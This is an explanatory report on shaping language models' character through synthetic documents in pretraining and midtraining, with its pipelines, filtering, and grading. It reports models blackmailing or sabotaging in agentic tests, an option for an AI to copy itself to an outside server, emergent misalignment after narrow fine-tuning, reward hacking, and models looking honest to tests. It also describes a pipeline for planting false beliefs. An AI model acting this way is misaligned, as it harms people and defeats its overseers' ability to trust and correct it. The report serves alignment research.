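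After post-training, adding good-AI documents late no longer had an advantage. With the prompt, the misalignment rate was 9% whether the documents were spread throughout training or added at the end, and 14% with midtraining alone. Adding them late is still attractive to developers because it needs far less synthetic text, works on an existing base model, and can be tried again if the result is poor. Misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining, which suggests that even less text might have been enough.

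Geodesic Research, the Cambridge group that led the experiment, has since shifted from full pretraining runs toward midtraining. The group says AI companies advised it that changes to midtraining are easier for them to adopt. Working on midtraining also lets it use larger open models that others have already pretrained. The group still considers the basic method promising, but says it is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training used for real products.

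### The cost in capability

On seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, the unfiltered model averaged 49% after post-training. The main good-AI model averaged 45%, and the two versions with late documents averaged 47%. The main model's score fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning but stayed the same on following instructions.

The good behaviour in the documents probably did not cause this loss. The model trained on bad-AI documents throughout pretraining fell to 54% on the same physical reasoning test and averaged 46% overall. Tice and colleagues point out that the creators of the web dataset had tuned it for high scores on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower them. Adding documents this way also changed the order in which the model saw everything else. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't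 measure how much scores vary by chance.

### Further training

Developers and users often continue training a finished model to improve its skills. In a draft from December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that harmless extra training on quiz questions and Python code pushed models back towards their behaviour before post-training. That would have made good pretraining especially valuable, because models would return to the behaviour it taught them when later safety training wore off. When the researchers repeated the test with much more data, the pattern disappeared, and they added a note to the draft saying that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The models in the repeated test largely kept the behaviour they had at the end of post-training, whether good or bad.

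However, no version was consistently more resistant than the others to harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on subtly bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This kind of narrow training produces emergent misalignment, and it did so in every model. After the financial training, the good-AI model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

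The two-character calculation suggests how a large head start can disappear so quickly. If a piece of reckless advice were three times as likely to come from the scheming character as from the candid one, and the model updated its probabilities strictly, three such examples would multiply the scheming character's odds by 27. That would more than cancel the 15-fold advantage that the documents gave the candid character. On this simplified account, a steady supply of contrary evidence can outweigh a good starting point. O'Brien says he and his colleagues are now testing midtraining documents that explain such misbehaviour away, with "modestly positive results" so far.

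### How much the result can bear

Every result comes from having models choose between two written options. Models this small can't carry out long tasks with tools, so the researchers could not give them the agentic misalignment test or observe them in a realistic setting. Choosing the sentence in which an AI reports a security flaw is much easier than noticing the flaw during a long task and reporting it unprompted. The test does respond to real changes, since models scored much worse after the harmful fine-tuning. It therefore measures reasonably well what a model expects an AI to do, but it is a weaker measure of what the model itself would do.

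The researchers trained only one model per condition because of the cost. Their margins of error, usually one or two points, reflect how the score changes with the wording and order of the questions, not how much it would change if the same training were repeated from a different random start. The December draft allows a rough comparison with the later version. Its model trained on filtered text, with good-AI documents in midtraining, chose the misaligned action 35% of the time after post-training and without the prompt. A similar model in the later version did so 20% of the time. The researchers had produced many more documents in between, so the two aren't exact repeats, but the gap is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size. A fall from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss as noise, though smaller differences, such as the six points added by the bad-AI documents,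 could well be noise.

The most serious dispute is about how closely the documents resembled the test. For each article question, about 2,800 documents described the same situation and the right choice. The researchers avoided copying the answers into the documents, but a model could still do well by memorizing what the AI in them did in that scenario.

The textbook questions were meant to rule this out, and the fall from 40% to 6% on them is the best evidence that the model learned something more general. But they are fairly similar to the article questions, since one model wrote both sets in the same format and on overlapping themes. One article question offers the AI a chance to copy itself to an outside server through a security hole, and one textbook question offers it a route around several layers of safety defences. In both, the aligned choice is to report the weakness and not use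 it. Many other questions in both sets have similar answers, so a model would score well on either set if it had learned only that AI systems report problems to their overseers, which is a useful habit but much narrower than good character.

In a further experiment, the researchers tried midtraining on two collections of fiction that contained no scenarios drawn from the test. One consisted of classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with kind and steadfast AI companions added. The other contained stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, and the researchers then told the model that it was that being. Both did much worse than the documents written around the test questions, although the second gave some improvement over the unfiltered model.

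When the researchers posted their draft on a forum, one reader was surprised that the stories had such a weak effect and guessed that much of the main effect came from how closely the documents resembled the questions. One of the researchers replied that the difference might instead come from how much the texts say about AI. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and he estimated that the stories about the invented being contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how it should behave. In the paper, Tice and colleagues accept that the resemblance "may be the primary driver" of the difference, and list how densely the documents discuss AI as another possible cause.

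If density matters most, a developer needs to write plainer and more informative documents. If closeness matters most, the developer has to foresee the situations in which good behaviour will be needed, which is hardest for AI systems doing work that people don't understand. The researchers propose a test in which the stories about the invented being are written from the same scenarios as their main documents. A fuller test would also keep the number of statements about an AI's conduct fixed while making the scenarios gradually less similar to the questions.

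## How developers write documents that describe a character

Tens of thousands of documents are too many for a team to write by hand, so a language model writes them. The developer controls what they contain, including whether they are plainer or more closely matched, by instructing the model.

### A pipeline built for false beliefs

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a pipeline that many later studies have adapted. They wanted to give models false beliefs, which has some uses in safety. For example, a model that has learned a wrong recipe for a poison is less likely to reveal the right one to someone who gets past its safeguards. One of their harmless test beliefs was that cakes need a 450-degree oven and frozen butter. For a belief like that, the pipeline works as follows:

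1. The developer provides a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the belief is true.
2. A model breaks the description down into key facts, such as that good bakers use frozen butter.
3. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as a recipe blog or a cookery course handbook.
4. It expands each type into specific ideas, such as a blog post by someone whose sponge failed because the butter was soft.
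5. It writes several documents for each idea.
6. It criticises each document and revises it to be more realistic and consistent.

The developer then trains another model on the documents with the ordinary prediction loss. Wang and colleagues usually used about 40,000 documents, and most of their experiments were on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained models accepted a wide range of false statements but resisted the most outlandish ones. After training on documents describing an inverse cube law of gravity, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of this law and the real one and asked which was true, it identified the real one.

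They also tested whether synthetic, machine-written documents teach a model as well as real ones. They compared news reports about events that happened after the model's training data ended with the same number of tokens of synthetic documents about those events. The model learned about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real ones.

The steps between the facts and the documents are there to create variety. A model that receives the same request thousands of times tends to return thousands of similar texts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which concerns models that recognise a test without putting this into words, started from 11 key facts. Its pipeline generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes

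11 × 75 × 40 = 33,000

ideas, with between one and ten documents for each.

For planting a single belief, though, varied formats may matter less than consistency. Wang and colleagues found that a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as a million tokens of finished documents on their strictest measure, in which the model sees the true and false accounts side by side.

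### From a belief to a character

To describe a character, developers replace the universe context with a constitution or a list of traits. Kutasov and colleagues published the instructions for one of the pipelines Anthropic uses for Claude. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It drafts several documents for each subtype with the constitution in its context. A new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each draft, and a final step scores the results for consistency with the constitution and discards those with low scores.

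A preamble at every stage explains what the collection is for and what its documents should be like. They should be documents that would plausibly exist in a world where Anthropic had released the constitution, including some that are critical of it or neutral. They must not include named experts, dates or links, because these details would be invented and the model might learn them as facts. Some documents can leave out the constitution entirely, such as stories about an AI that happens to act in line with it.

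Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of document. Some described Claude as following the constitution, and others described AI systems in general as following it. A third kind stated that an AI which follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in others, which the researchers hoped would tie the traits together. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The researchers think that open discussion lets the model explore details that a list of rules would not, and that the variety of formats also helped.

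Developers can also get variety by generating the assistant's behavior and the document's format separately. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues built one pool of things an assistant might do and another of document types that might record them. Combining the pools makes it less likely that honesty, for example, appears only in news reports.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. Before generating each document, they decided which trait it should show, how Gemini's actions would show it, and why those actions count as an example of the trait. The document can convey this reason through someone who quotes Gemini's explanation, an observer who infers the reason, or consequences that make it obvious.

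### Rewriting, filtering and mixing

Wang and colleagues first reported that revising drafts greatly strengthened the planted beliefs. Two months later, they added a correction explaining that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. Those drafts were therefore unusually poor, and revision was repairing them. With the bug fixed, revision helped more modestly.

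Kutasov and colleagues saw a far larger effect in related example conversations, in which Claude gives advice on ethical dilemmas. When they left out the final rewrite, the trained model's misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. But those were conversations, not documents, and the drafts came from Claude Sonnet 4, an old model now. The researchers expect that newer models could draft and improve a response in one step.

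Google DeepMind advises developers with small budgets to save the most expensive model for critique and rewriting, possibly because a model can judge a text more easily than it can foresee which choices will turn out badly. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write the universe context, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 listed document types, and Haiku 4.5, the cheapest, wrote about 56,000 documents.

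*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes its pipeline in unusual detail. In its main setting, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One collection of documents describes clerks who follow a fictional charter, and the other describes clerks who minimise cost. A planning model chose each document's title, audience and summary from 36 kinds of situation and 68 document types. Its only background was a 52-word text, identical for both collections, so it could not give them different topics. Different topics might have made the models trained on them behave differently for reasons unrelated to the charter.

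After each document had been rewritten once, another model checked whether the document stated the rule correctly, covered its assigned part of the rule, contained sound reasoning, added no new rules and read naturally. Simple programs removed documents that were very short or that copied twelve words in a row from the rule. About 81% of the documents in the two matched collections remained.

The programs also removed near-duplicates. They split each document into all its overlapping five-character sequences and compared the resulting sets A and B with the Jaccard index:

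J = (number of sequences in both A and B) / (number of sequences in A or B)

Scores range from 0 for two documents with nothing in common to 1 for identical documents. The researchers set the limit at 0.72. If two documents each contain 1,000 distinct sequences, they reach that limit when they share about 837, because 837 / (2,000 − 837) ≈ 0.72. This catches lightly edited copies but would miss two stories with the same plot in different words.

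The last step before training is to mix the documents with ordinary text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and *Shallow Beliefs* both used equal amounts of each, while Tice and colleagues used only 1% synthetic text. Developers mix the two partly to stop the model from bringing up the new material everywhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also put a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model would associate the new facts with the tag and not mention them in unrelated conversations.

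Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had the opposite problem. Its models could recall the new facts when asked but didn't use them in tests. Apollo's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes dropping the tag, and in some experiments the ordinary text too, so that the models would recall the facts more readily without being asked. A developer training a disposition such as honesty wants it to affect the model's conduct in every conversation without making the model keep talking about it.

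### Stories about AI and the name Claude

Anthropic turned to stories partly because of an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI agent can sabotage cancer research, and varied only the agent's name. The model misbehaved quite often when the agent was called Claude, and considerably more often when the agent had a randomly chosen name.

They attribute this to Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so offered little guidance for an agent with access to a company's email. The model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI in such a story would probably act. The name Claude brought back some of the trained character. In terms of the persona calculation, the name changed how likely each character was, without necessarily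 changing the characters themselves.

If this is right, documents that only describe Claude may not change the model's expectations of other AI systems, and it falls back on those expectations when a prompt doesn't resemble a conversation with Claude. Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated openly fictional stories about AI systems that act in line with Claude's constitution. They showed a base model the constitution, told it that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI, and gave it a title and a length. The instructions didn't mention blackmail or sabotage.

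The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on a general set of chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less in the agentic misalignment scenarios than a model that had only the chat training. Since the later training was the same for both, this fairly directly supports the idea that expectations about AI in general affect what a model does. Tice and colleagues had weak results with fiction. Anthropic's stories may have done more because they were about AI throughout and followed a detailed description of how it should behave, but the models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

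Larger collections had larger effects. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A similar mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%. These are large reductions for documents that never described the test. Still, a model that blackmails someone in a fifth of the runs is far from safe. Anthropic reached lower rates in its products by adding other kinds of training.

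### Why stories can show motives

A demonstration shows what an assistant did and perhaps the explanation it gave the user, but the same action can fit several motives. An AI agent that reports its own billing error may care about the customer, or may expect someone to find the error anyway. These motives lead to different conduct when nobody is likely to check.

A narrator can explain why a character acts by describing what it noticed, weighed and wanted. A model trained to predict the next sentence of such a story learns to predict the honest act from the honest motive. Documents can also do this without scripting the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which developers may prefer to leave alone. Developers need to describe motives carefully, because Hu and colleagues found that documents about a well-behaved Claude also taught one model to think about reward.

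Kutasov and colleagues put particular effort into stories about what they call good "mental health". The stories follow the inner monologue of an AI that sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. They reasoned that a model learns what characters are like mostly from text about people, so an AI with the habits of a psychologically healthy person might also generalise like one. Many of the stories were about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 of them (about 30 million tokens) to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in the scenarios by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

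The experiment doesn't show that the stories worked because of their focus on psychological health. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might have worked as well. The experiment also used the earlier documents alone as its baseline, so the stories may have helped partly by making the collection larger.

### Documents or conversations

A developer could teach the constitution through conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. Kutasov and colleagues compared this format with documents. They wrote several sets of documents with different framings, such as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to be like in practice, and what Claude prefers. For each document, they had Claude write a question that the document, lightly rephrased, would answer. This produced conversations with nearly the same content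 as the documents, and they trained separate models on each version.

Training on each set of documents gave better results than training on its conversational counterpart on tests of what the model knew about the constitution and whether it made things up about it. The documents did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values, which test behaviour more than knowledge, and conversational training usually improves behaviour.

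Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations, but they suggest an explanation. During pretraining, a model takes in a great deal of true information from articles and books, so it learns to treat statements in that form as facts about the world. Conversations mostly teach it how to use what it has already learned. If it is trained to give an answer that contains new information, it might learn the information, but it might instead learn that the assistant makes up confident answers on that subject.

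The model doesn't automatically apply this knowledge to itself. It answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Patterns that no single document shows

Anthropic reports mostly success, but Google DeepMind had more trouble. Its researchers spent many weeks midtraining Gemini 3 Flash without getting positive results, and the training often severely damaged the model's abilities. They suspect that one cause was starting from a model that had already been through some post-training, so the documents overwrote its basic chat skills. The damage also made the test results harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer use a tool will not use it to do harm. It may even output a made-up reason for not using the tool, which can look like a principled refusal.

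Apollo Research trained models on documents after post-training and saw a related kind of damage. Some of its models sometimes failed to end a response and continued with random tokens or text that looked like a web page. This happened in 2% to 10% of responses from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, and almost never with another, Kimi K2.5.

Repetition caused a subtler problem. Google DeepMind used an early set of example conversations to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The researchers describe the intended behavior as a rule, "if X then Y", where X is a situation that calls for trait Y. If nearly every training example contains X, a model can predict the data just as well by learning "always Y".

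A model is more likely to learn when a trait doesn't apply if many of its training documents show such cases. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model expects the trait with 99% probability in every situation. Each document in which the AI rightly doesn't show the trait then adds 4.6 to the prediction loss, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 1%. If such documents make up a fifth of the collection, the mistake adds an average of 0.2 × 4.6 = 0.92 per document, and training will push the model to learn when the trait applies. If they make up one in a thousand, the mistake adds less than 0.005 per document, and training will do little to correct it.

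This suggests including many documents in which the trait would be out of place. It may also explain why Google DeepMind got poor results from a short list of traits, which led the writing model to force them into situations where they didn't belong. The source text that worked best explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

A reviewer who reads documents one at a time can't see that a pattern is too common. Google DeepMind therefore built a three-step check for whole collections:

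1. Scan: a language model reads several batches of examples and lists the patterns that recur within each batch.
2. Cluster: the researchers' program merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps only patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. Count: a model turns each remaining pattern into a yes-or-no test and applies it to a larger sample, using a loose and a strict version of the test.

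The researchers found that characters in their midtraining documents often criticised Gemini, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. They called this the "conversion arc" and suspect that it sent the model a muddled signal. They used "propaganda" to describe text that praised the model in corporate language without describing anything it did. They added both patterns to a list of things for the writing model to avoid.

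Some patterns are as specific as a single name. Apollo Research found 439,000 occurrences of "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. It dealt with this by listing overused names and phrases in the instructions and supplying random names. Anthropic's drafting prompt has a similar list of banned names, including "Sarah" and "Chen".

Google DeepMind also tested removing a common pattern from its example conversations, in which many responses opened by validating the user's emotions. After the researchers filtered out those examples and retrained the model, the share of its responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. They had expected the habit to make the model more likely to endorse a user's delusions, but the filtered and unfiltered models did about equally well on a test for this. Models can evidently pick up habits from synthetic data that don't affect their results on a safety test.

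With these changes, midtraining improved Gemini's results on most of the safety tests, often adding to the gains from example conversations, and left its general abilities about the same. The researchers' advice lists how their successful collections differed from their failed ones. They did not test the changes one by one, so some may have made no difference.

### When a document says what an AI did not do

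Developers also have to be careful about how documents describe bad conduct. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) call a model's failure to learn negations in its training text "negation neglect". *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites their work as an example of how document training can teach knowledge imperfectly. In a bad case, a model trained on the statement that an agent did not read its manager's private emails might associate such agents with reading private emails.

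The prediction loss may explain this. In the sentence "The agent did not read the manager's private emails", the word "not" is one token among about ten. A model that predicts agents will read such emails might give "not" a probability of 10%, which adds 2.3 to the loss, while a model that predicts they won't might give it 90%, which adds 0.1. Both models can predict the words after "not" about equally well. Most of the sentence therefore trains the model to connect agents with private emails, and only the word "not" trains it to predict that agents will leave them unread.

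A developer might naturally portray a good AI by writing a story in which it considers blackmail and declines. The story might include a page about the affair the AI could reveal, the threat it could make and the likely result, but only one sentence about the refusal. If a model trained on the story overlooks the refusal, it could learn mainly that AI agents in this position consider blackmail.

The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this danger is limited, since many of their good-AI documents took this form and still worked. But those documents were also meant to give the AI's reasons for its choice, so they didn't rely only on saying what the AI did not do. A writer can also avoid relying on that by stating what the agent did instead. For example, the agent might tell the manager that it had seen the emails, then hand over its work to the new system.

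Anthropic's preamble is stricter about real models. It bars any example of Claude or another existing AI model behaving badly, because a model could learn that this is how it behaves. The rule doesn't clearly cover an invented AI that feels a temptation and resists it. Leaving out temptation altogether could also have a drawback, if Tice and colleagues are right that a model learns what to avoid partly by reading about it.

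## Where the judging of outputs comes back in

Anthropic's ban on documents that show real AI models behaving badly only works if someone, usually another language model, checks the documents. Judgement enters the process at four points:

| Point in the process | Who judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A language model | Draft documents |
| Filtering | A language model or a smaller classifier | Finished documents |
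| Post-training | People, programs or reward models | Responses and actions |
| Choosing a document set | Developers, using tests | How models trained on each set behave |

Rewriting and filtering work on texts that the model in training didn't write, while post-training and the choice of a document set depend on how models behave. The difference matters because graders make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores can learn to produce whatever they wrongly reward.

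Suppose a grader mistakes a confident tone for honesty. If it filters documents, it will let through some stories about overconfident AI systems, but only as many as the writing model happened to produce. If it scores answers for reinforcement learning, every confident answer it rewards makes the next one more likely, and the model may end up overconfident almost everywhere. Filtering documents is therefore still vulnerable to a grader's mistakes, but it mostly avoids training a model to adapt to them. A developer who keeps adjusting the writing instructions until more documents pass will still drift towards the filter's mistakes.

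### What a reviewer can recognise

Kutasov and colleagues tell the model reviewing Anthropic's documents that refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice. The model has to judge which situations are ambiguous and what a good AI would do in them, and its answers become training data.

A filter can also check the wrong thing. In an early experiment, the same researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI agent faces temptations like those in the agentic misalignment test. They used a language model to remove any in which the agent gave in, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at identifying good behaviour in such situations. Training on transcripts in which the agent also reasoned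 about its values brought the rate down to about 3%. The experiment used conversations, but a document filter could also remove visible misconduct without selecting for good reasons.

The difficulty grows when the AI in the document is more capable than the reviewer. If a story shows an AI approving the design of its successor, a reviewer that can't tell whether the design is dangerous can't tell whether the approval is good judgement or a disaster. The reviewer will probably prefer conduct that looks responsible, and a model trained on the stories it selects would learn to look responsible. A reviewer that can't recognise good superhuman conduct also can't reliably write examples of it.

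Fiction offers a partial way around this, because the author decides the facts. A story can state that the design has a flaw, that the AI knows about it and that no person would ever notice. People can agree that the AI should report the flaw, although none of them could have found it. Documents like this could encourage a model to disclose what it knows, but they can't show it how to find the flaw, or what to do when people don't know what good conduct would be.

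### Scores inside pretraining

Some researchers have built the judging into pretraining. In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, an existing classifier estimated the probability that each sentence of the training text was toxic. The researchers used the negative of that probability as the sentence's score, R, and compared several ways of training with it.

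One was to filter out documents whose average score fell below a threshold. Another, reward-weighted regression, kept every sentence but multiplied its log probability by

exp(R / β)

where β controls how much the score matters. If β is 0.5, a harmless sentence with R = 0 keeps its full weight of 1, and a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic gets exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. The model still learns from the toxic sentence, but about a sixth as strongly.

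Conditional training, the method that worked best overall, puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each training sentence, and people later start the model's output with the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score of the model's samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of ability. Starting early also helped. On a measure of leaked personal details, a model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that got the feedback only in the second half of training.

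The classifier scored text written by people, so this training didn't use grades of the model's own outputs. But Korbak and colleagues then used the same classifier to score what the finished models wrote, and chose settings such as the threshold partly by those scores. If the classifier missed some kind of insult, insults of that kind would have been marked "good" in training and gone unnoticed in the results.

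Google soon used similar markers on a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went further. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, then filtered it, rewrote it and added new material based on it to train models of 1.7 billion parameters. To test these models, they gave them safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, a step that tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

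| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons in the style of web articles | 20.0% |

The researchers also tagged unsafe passages during pretraining so they could steer the model away from text likely to carry the tag. This reduced the rate to about 8%.

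The collection rated 0 did not produce a safer model than ordinary web text, though someone judging only the texts would have expected it to. The researchers learned this only by grading what the models did. They think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Some of the raters that Maini and colleagues tried made odd mistakes. One gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article had joked about the sun. Another found "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity" in a regional climate forecast. Anyone who reads the articles can see that these ratings are wrong. But the team mostly measured the raters by their agreement with another model, GPT-4o-mini, so a mistake the models shared would have counted as a correct answer.

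Encouraged by these two papers, Roger Dearnaley went further in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, arguing for pretraining on many clearly marked examples of aligned behaviour and then prompting for that behaviour. In the post's subtitle, Dearnaley asked whether this had solved "inner alignment", which means getting a trained system to adopt the goals its developers intended. Dearnaley later wrote, in a discussion of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, that the title was deliberately provocative and that the method was a significant advance but not a solution. The method also depends on someone being able to mark the examples correctly.

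More recent work at Meta brings graded outputs into pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, split each document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. A stronger model rewrites the continuation, and the model in training writes several of its own. A judge compares these with the original, and one version of the method trains the model to favour the best continuation over the worst. Early in training, the model's own attempts are poor, so training relies mostly on the original and the rewrite. As the model improves, the judge begins to rate its attempts highest.

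If the model learned only from originals and rewrites, this would be document training with a judge of texts. Once the judge also compares the model's own attempts, the model is learning from graded outputs, and the judge's biases can shape what it writes. Tan and colleagues found that their judge initially preferred continuations that felt finished over ones that fitted the context, and they had to train it to correct this. When they continued the pretraining of an existing model, their method improved safety by 18.5% and factual accuracy by 36.2% relative to ordinary pretraining. Developers can evidently benefit from grading outputs at this stage, so a method isn't necessarily free of such grading just because it works during pretraining.

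### Grades in post-training

In post-training, Tice and colleagues used the same preference pairs for all four models, so the pairs can't have been each model's own responses. Their training never used grades of the models' own outputs, although it did use judgements about other responses.

Companies that build products use much more grading. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning after training on its documents, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace doing reinforcement learning well. They don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encouraged it, and they want a way to make sure rewards are consistent with the constitution. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities on difficult tasks. A company could therefore teach honesty entirely through documents and still give high scores to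 work that only looks correct.

### Choosing a document set by its results

Developers rarely train the final model on the first set of documents they produce. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of their datasets as "one of the most important elements of this work". When a developer trains models on several sets and keeps the set that gave the best test results, the grading of those models' behaviour affects what the final model learns.

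Information theory puts a limit on this effect. Suppose a developer makes 64 document sets, trains a model on each and keeps the one that scores best. The test scores influence the final model only through the choice of one set out of 64, so they can pass on at most

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

which is the information in six yes-or-no answers. Reinforcement learning can pass on far more. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that each attempt at a task supplies roughly one bit when the score is simply pass or fail. A million attempts could therefore supply up to a million bits, about 170,000 times as much. The company puts the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, at 5.3 million bits.

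A pass/fail grade usually supplies less than one bit of information, because a predictable result carries little information. If a model passes 99% of the time, each attempt supplies about 0.08 bits on average, so a million attempts supply about 81,000 bits.

The six-bit limit means that selection can't fit a model closely to the quirks of a test. If one document set in a million would produce a model that passes the test through some elaborate deception, the chance that any of the 64 sets does so is at most 64 in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes what the model does next, and small steps towards deception can add up.

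But six bits are plenty for finding a common fault. If one set in ten produces a model that merely looks honest to the test, and the sets are independent, the chance that at least one of the 64 does so is

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%

If the test scores such models highest, the developer will almost certainly choose one.

A single bit can make the difference between a trustworthy model and a dangerous one, so the number of bits doesn't show how much behaviour changes either. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why reinforcement learning works so well when, by such arguments, it should be able to teach a model very little. In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics, reinforcement learning worked as well when it could adjust only a tiny set of added parameters as when it could change the whole model.

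The limit also covers only the final choice. Ten rounds of picking from 64 could pass on 60 bits, and a developer who reads the failures and writes new instructions passes on more. Judgements about the texts can pass on much more information than this. A filter that accepts or rejects 40,000 documents can supply up to 40,000 bits, and rewriting can supply many more.

Selecting with a test can still be much safer than training against it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, because aligned and misaligned models are equally common among those that pass. If the developer instead trains the model to pass and the test is easy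 to fool, the chance probably stays near 10%.

The benefit shrinks if good ideas are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of picking an idea that works from 1% to 2%. One reader objected that real ideas tend to succeed or fail together. This seems especially likely for document sets, since the same model may write all 64 from the same constitution. Selection can't remove a fault they all share.

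The choice of test matters too. Google DeepMind improved its method using an auditing model that adapts its questions over several turns as the test, and warned that using any of its other tests this way would carry a much greater risk of overfitting. When OpenAI tried the good-AI and bad-AI documents from the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the resulting models scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. A test that resembled the documents might have shown a clear advantage for one of the models, but that advantage tended to disappear after training for reasoning. As *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out, what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment, so they need some tests that play no part in the selection.

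### How far "ungraded" holds

The training step is accurately called "ungraded" even if a filter chose the documents, as long as the model being trained didn't write them. That condition is becoming harder to apply because companies now use their current models to write, rewrite and score training data for later ones.

Document training moves much of the judging from outputs to texts, which people can read in advance and whose facts the author controls. It doesn't entirely replace judging outputs, because developers still test what the trained models do and often grade it in later reinforcement learning.

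## How documents affect what a model learns from later demonstrations

After training a model on documents, a developer usually trains it on demonstrations, which can fit more than one motive. An assistant that reports its billing errors in every example may care about the customer, or it may expect someone to find the errors. By the updating rule from the persona account, such examples leave the odds between the two motives unchanged, however many there are, so the earlier documents could determine which motive the model ends up with. But a few demonstrations that only one motive would produce could outweigh the documents.

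### Identical demonstrations, different values

Li and colleagues used opinions about cheese to test whether documents can determine which motive a model learns from demonstrations. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have that preference because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is popular in America, or because of its taste.

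Before training on the transcripts, one copy was trained on documents that attributed Llama's tastes to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. The pro-American samples that Li and colleagues published include a survey of Llama's food preferences and a review, written as if by Llama, of a Monterey Jack from a family-owned creamery in California.

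After both copies were trained on the same cheese transcripts, the first consistently preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the transcripts showed these values less strongly.

The documents must have caused the difference between the two copies, since the transcripts were the same. It is less clear that they changed what the models learned from the transcripts. Reading about affordability might make a model thriftier by itself, with the cheese transcripts adding a separate effect of their own. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues separate these possibilities with an interaction term:

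I = T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model chooses the affordable option 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 35% with demonstrations only and 40% with documents only. If the two effects simply add up, training on both gives 45% and I is zero. If training on both gives 60%, I is 15 points, and the documents have changed the effect of the demonstrations.

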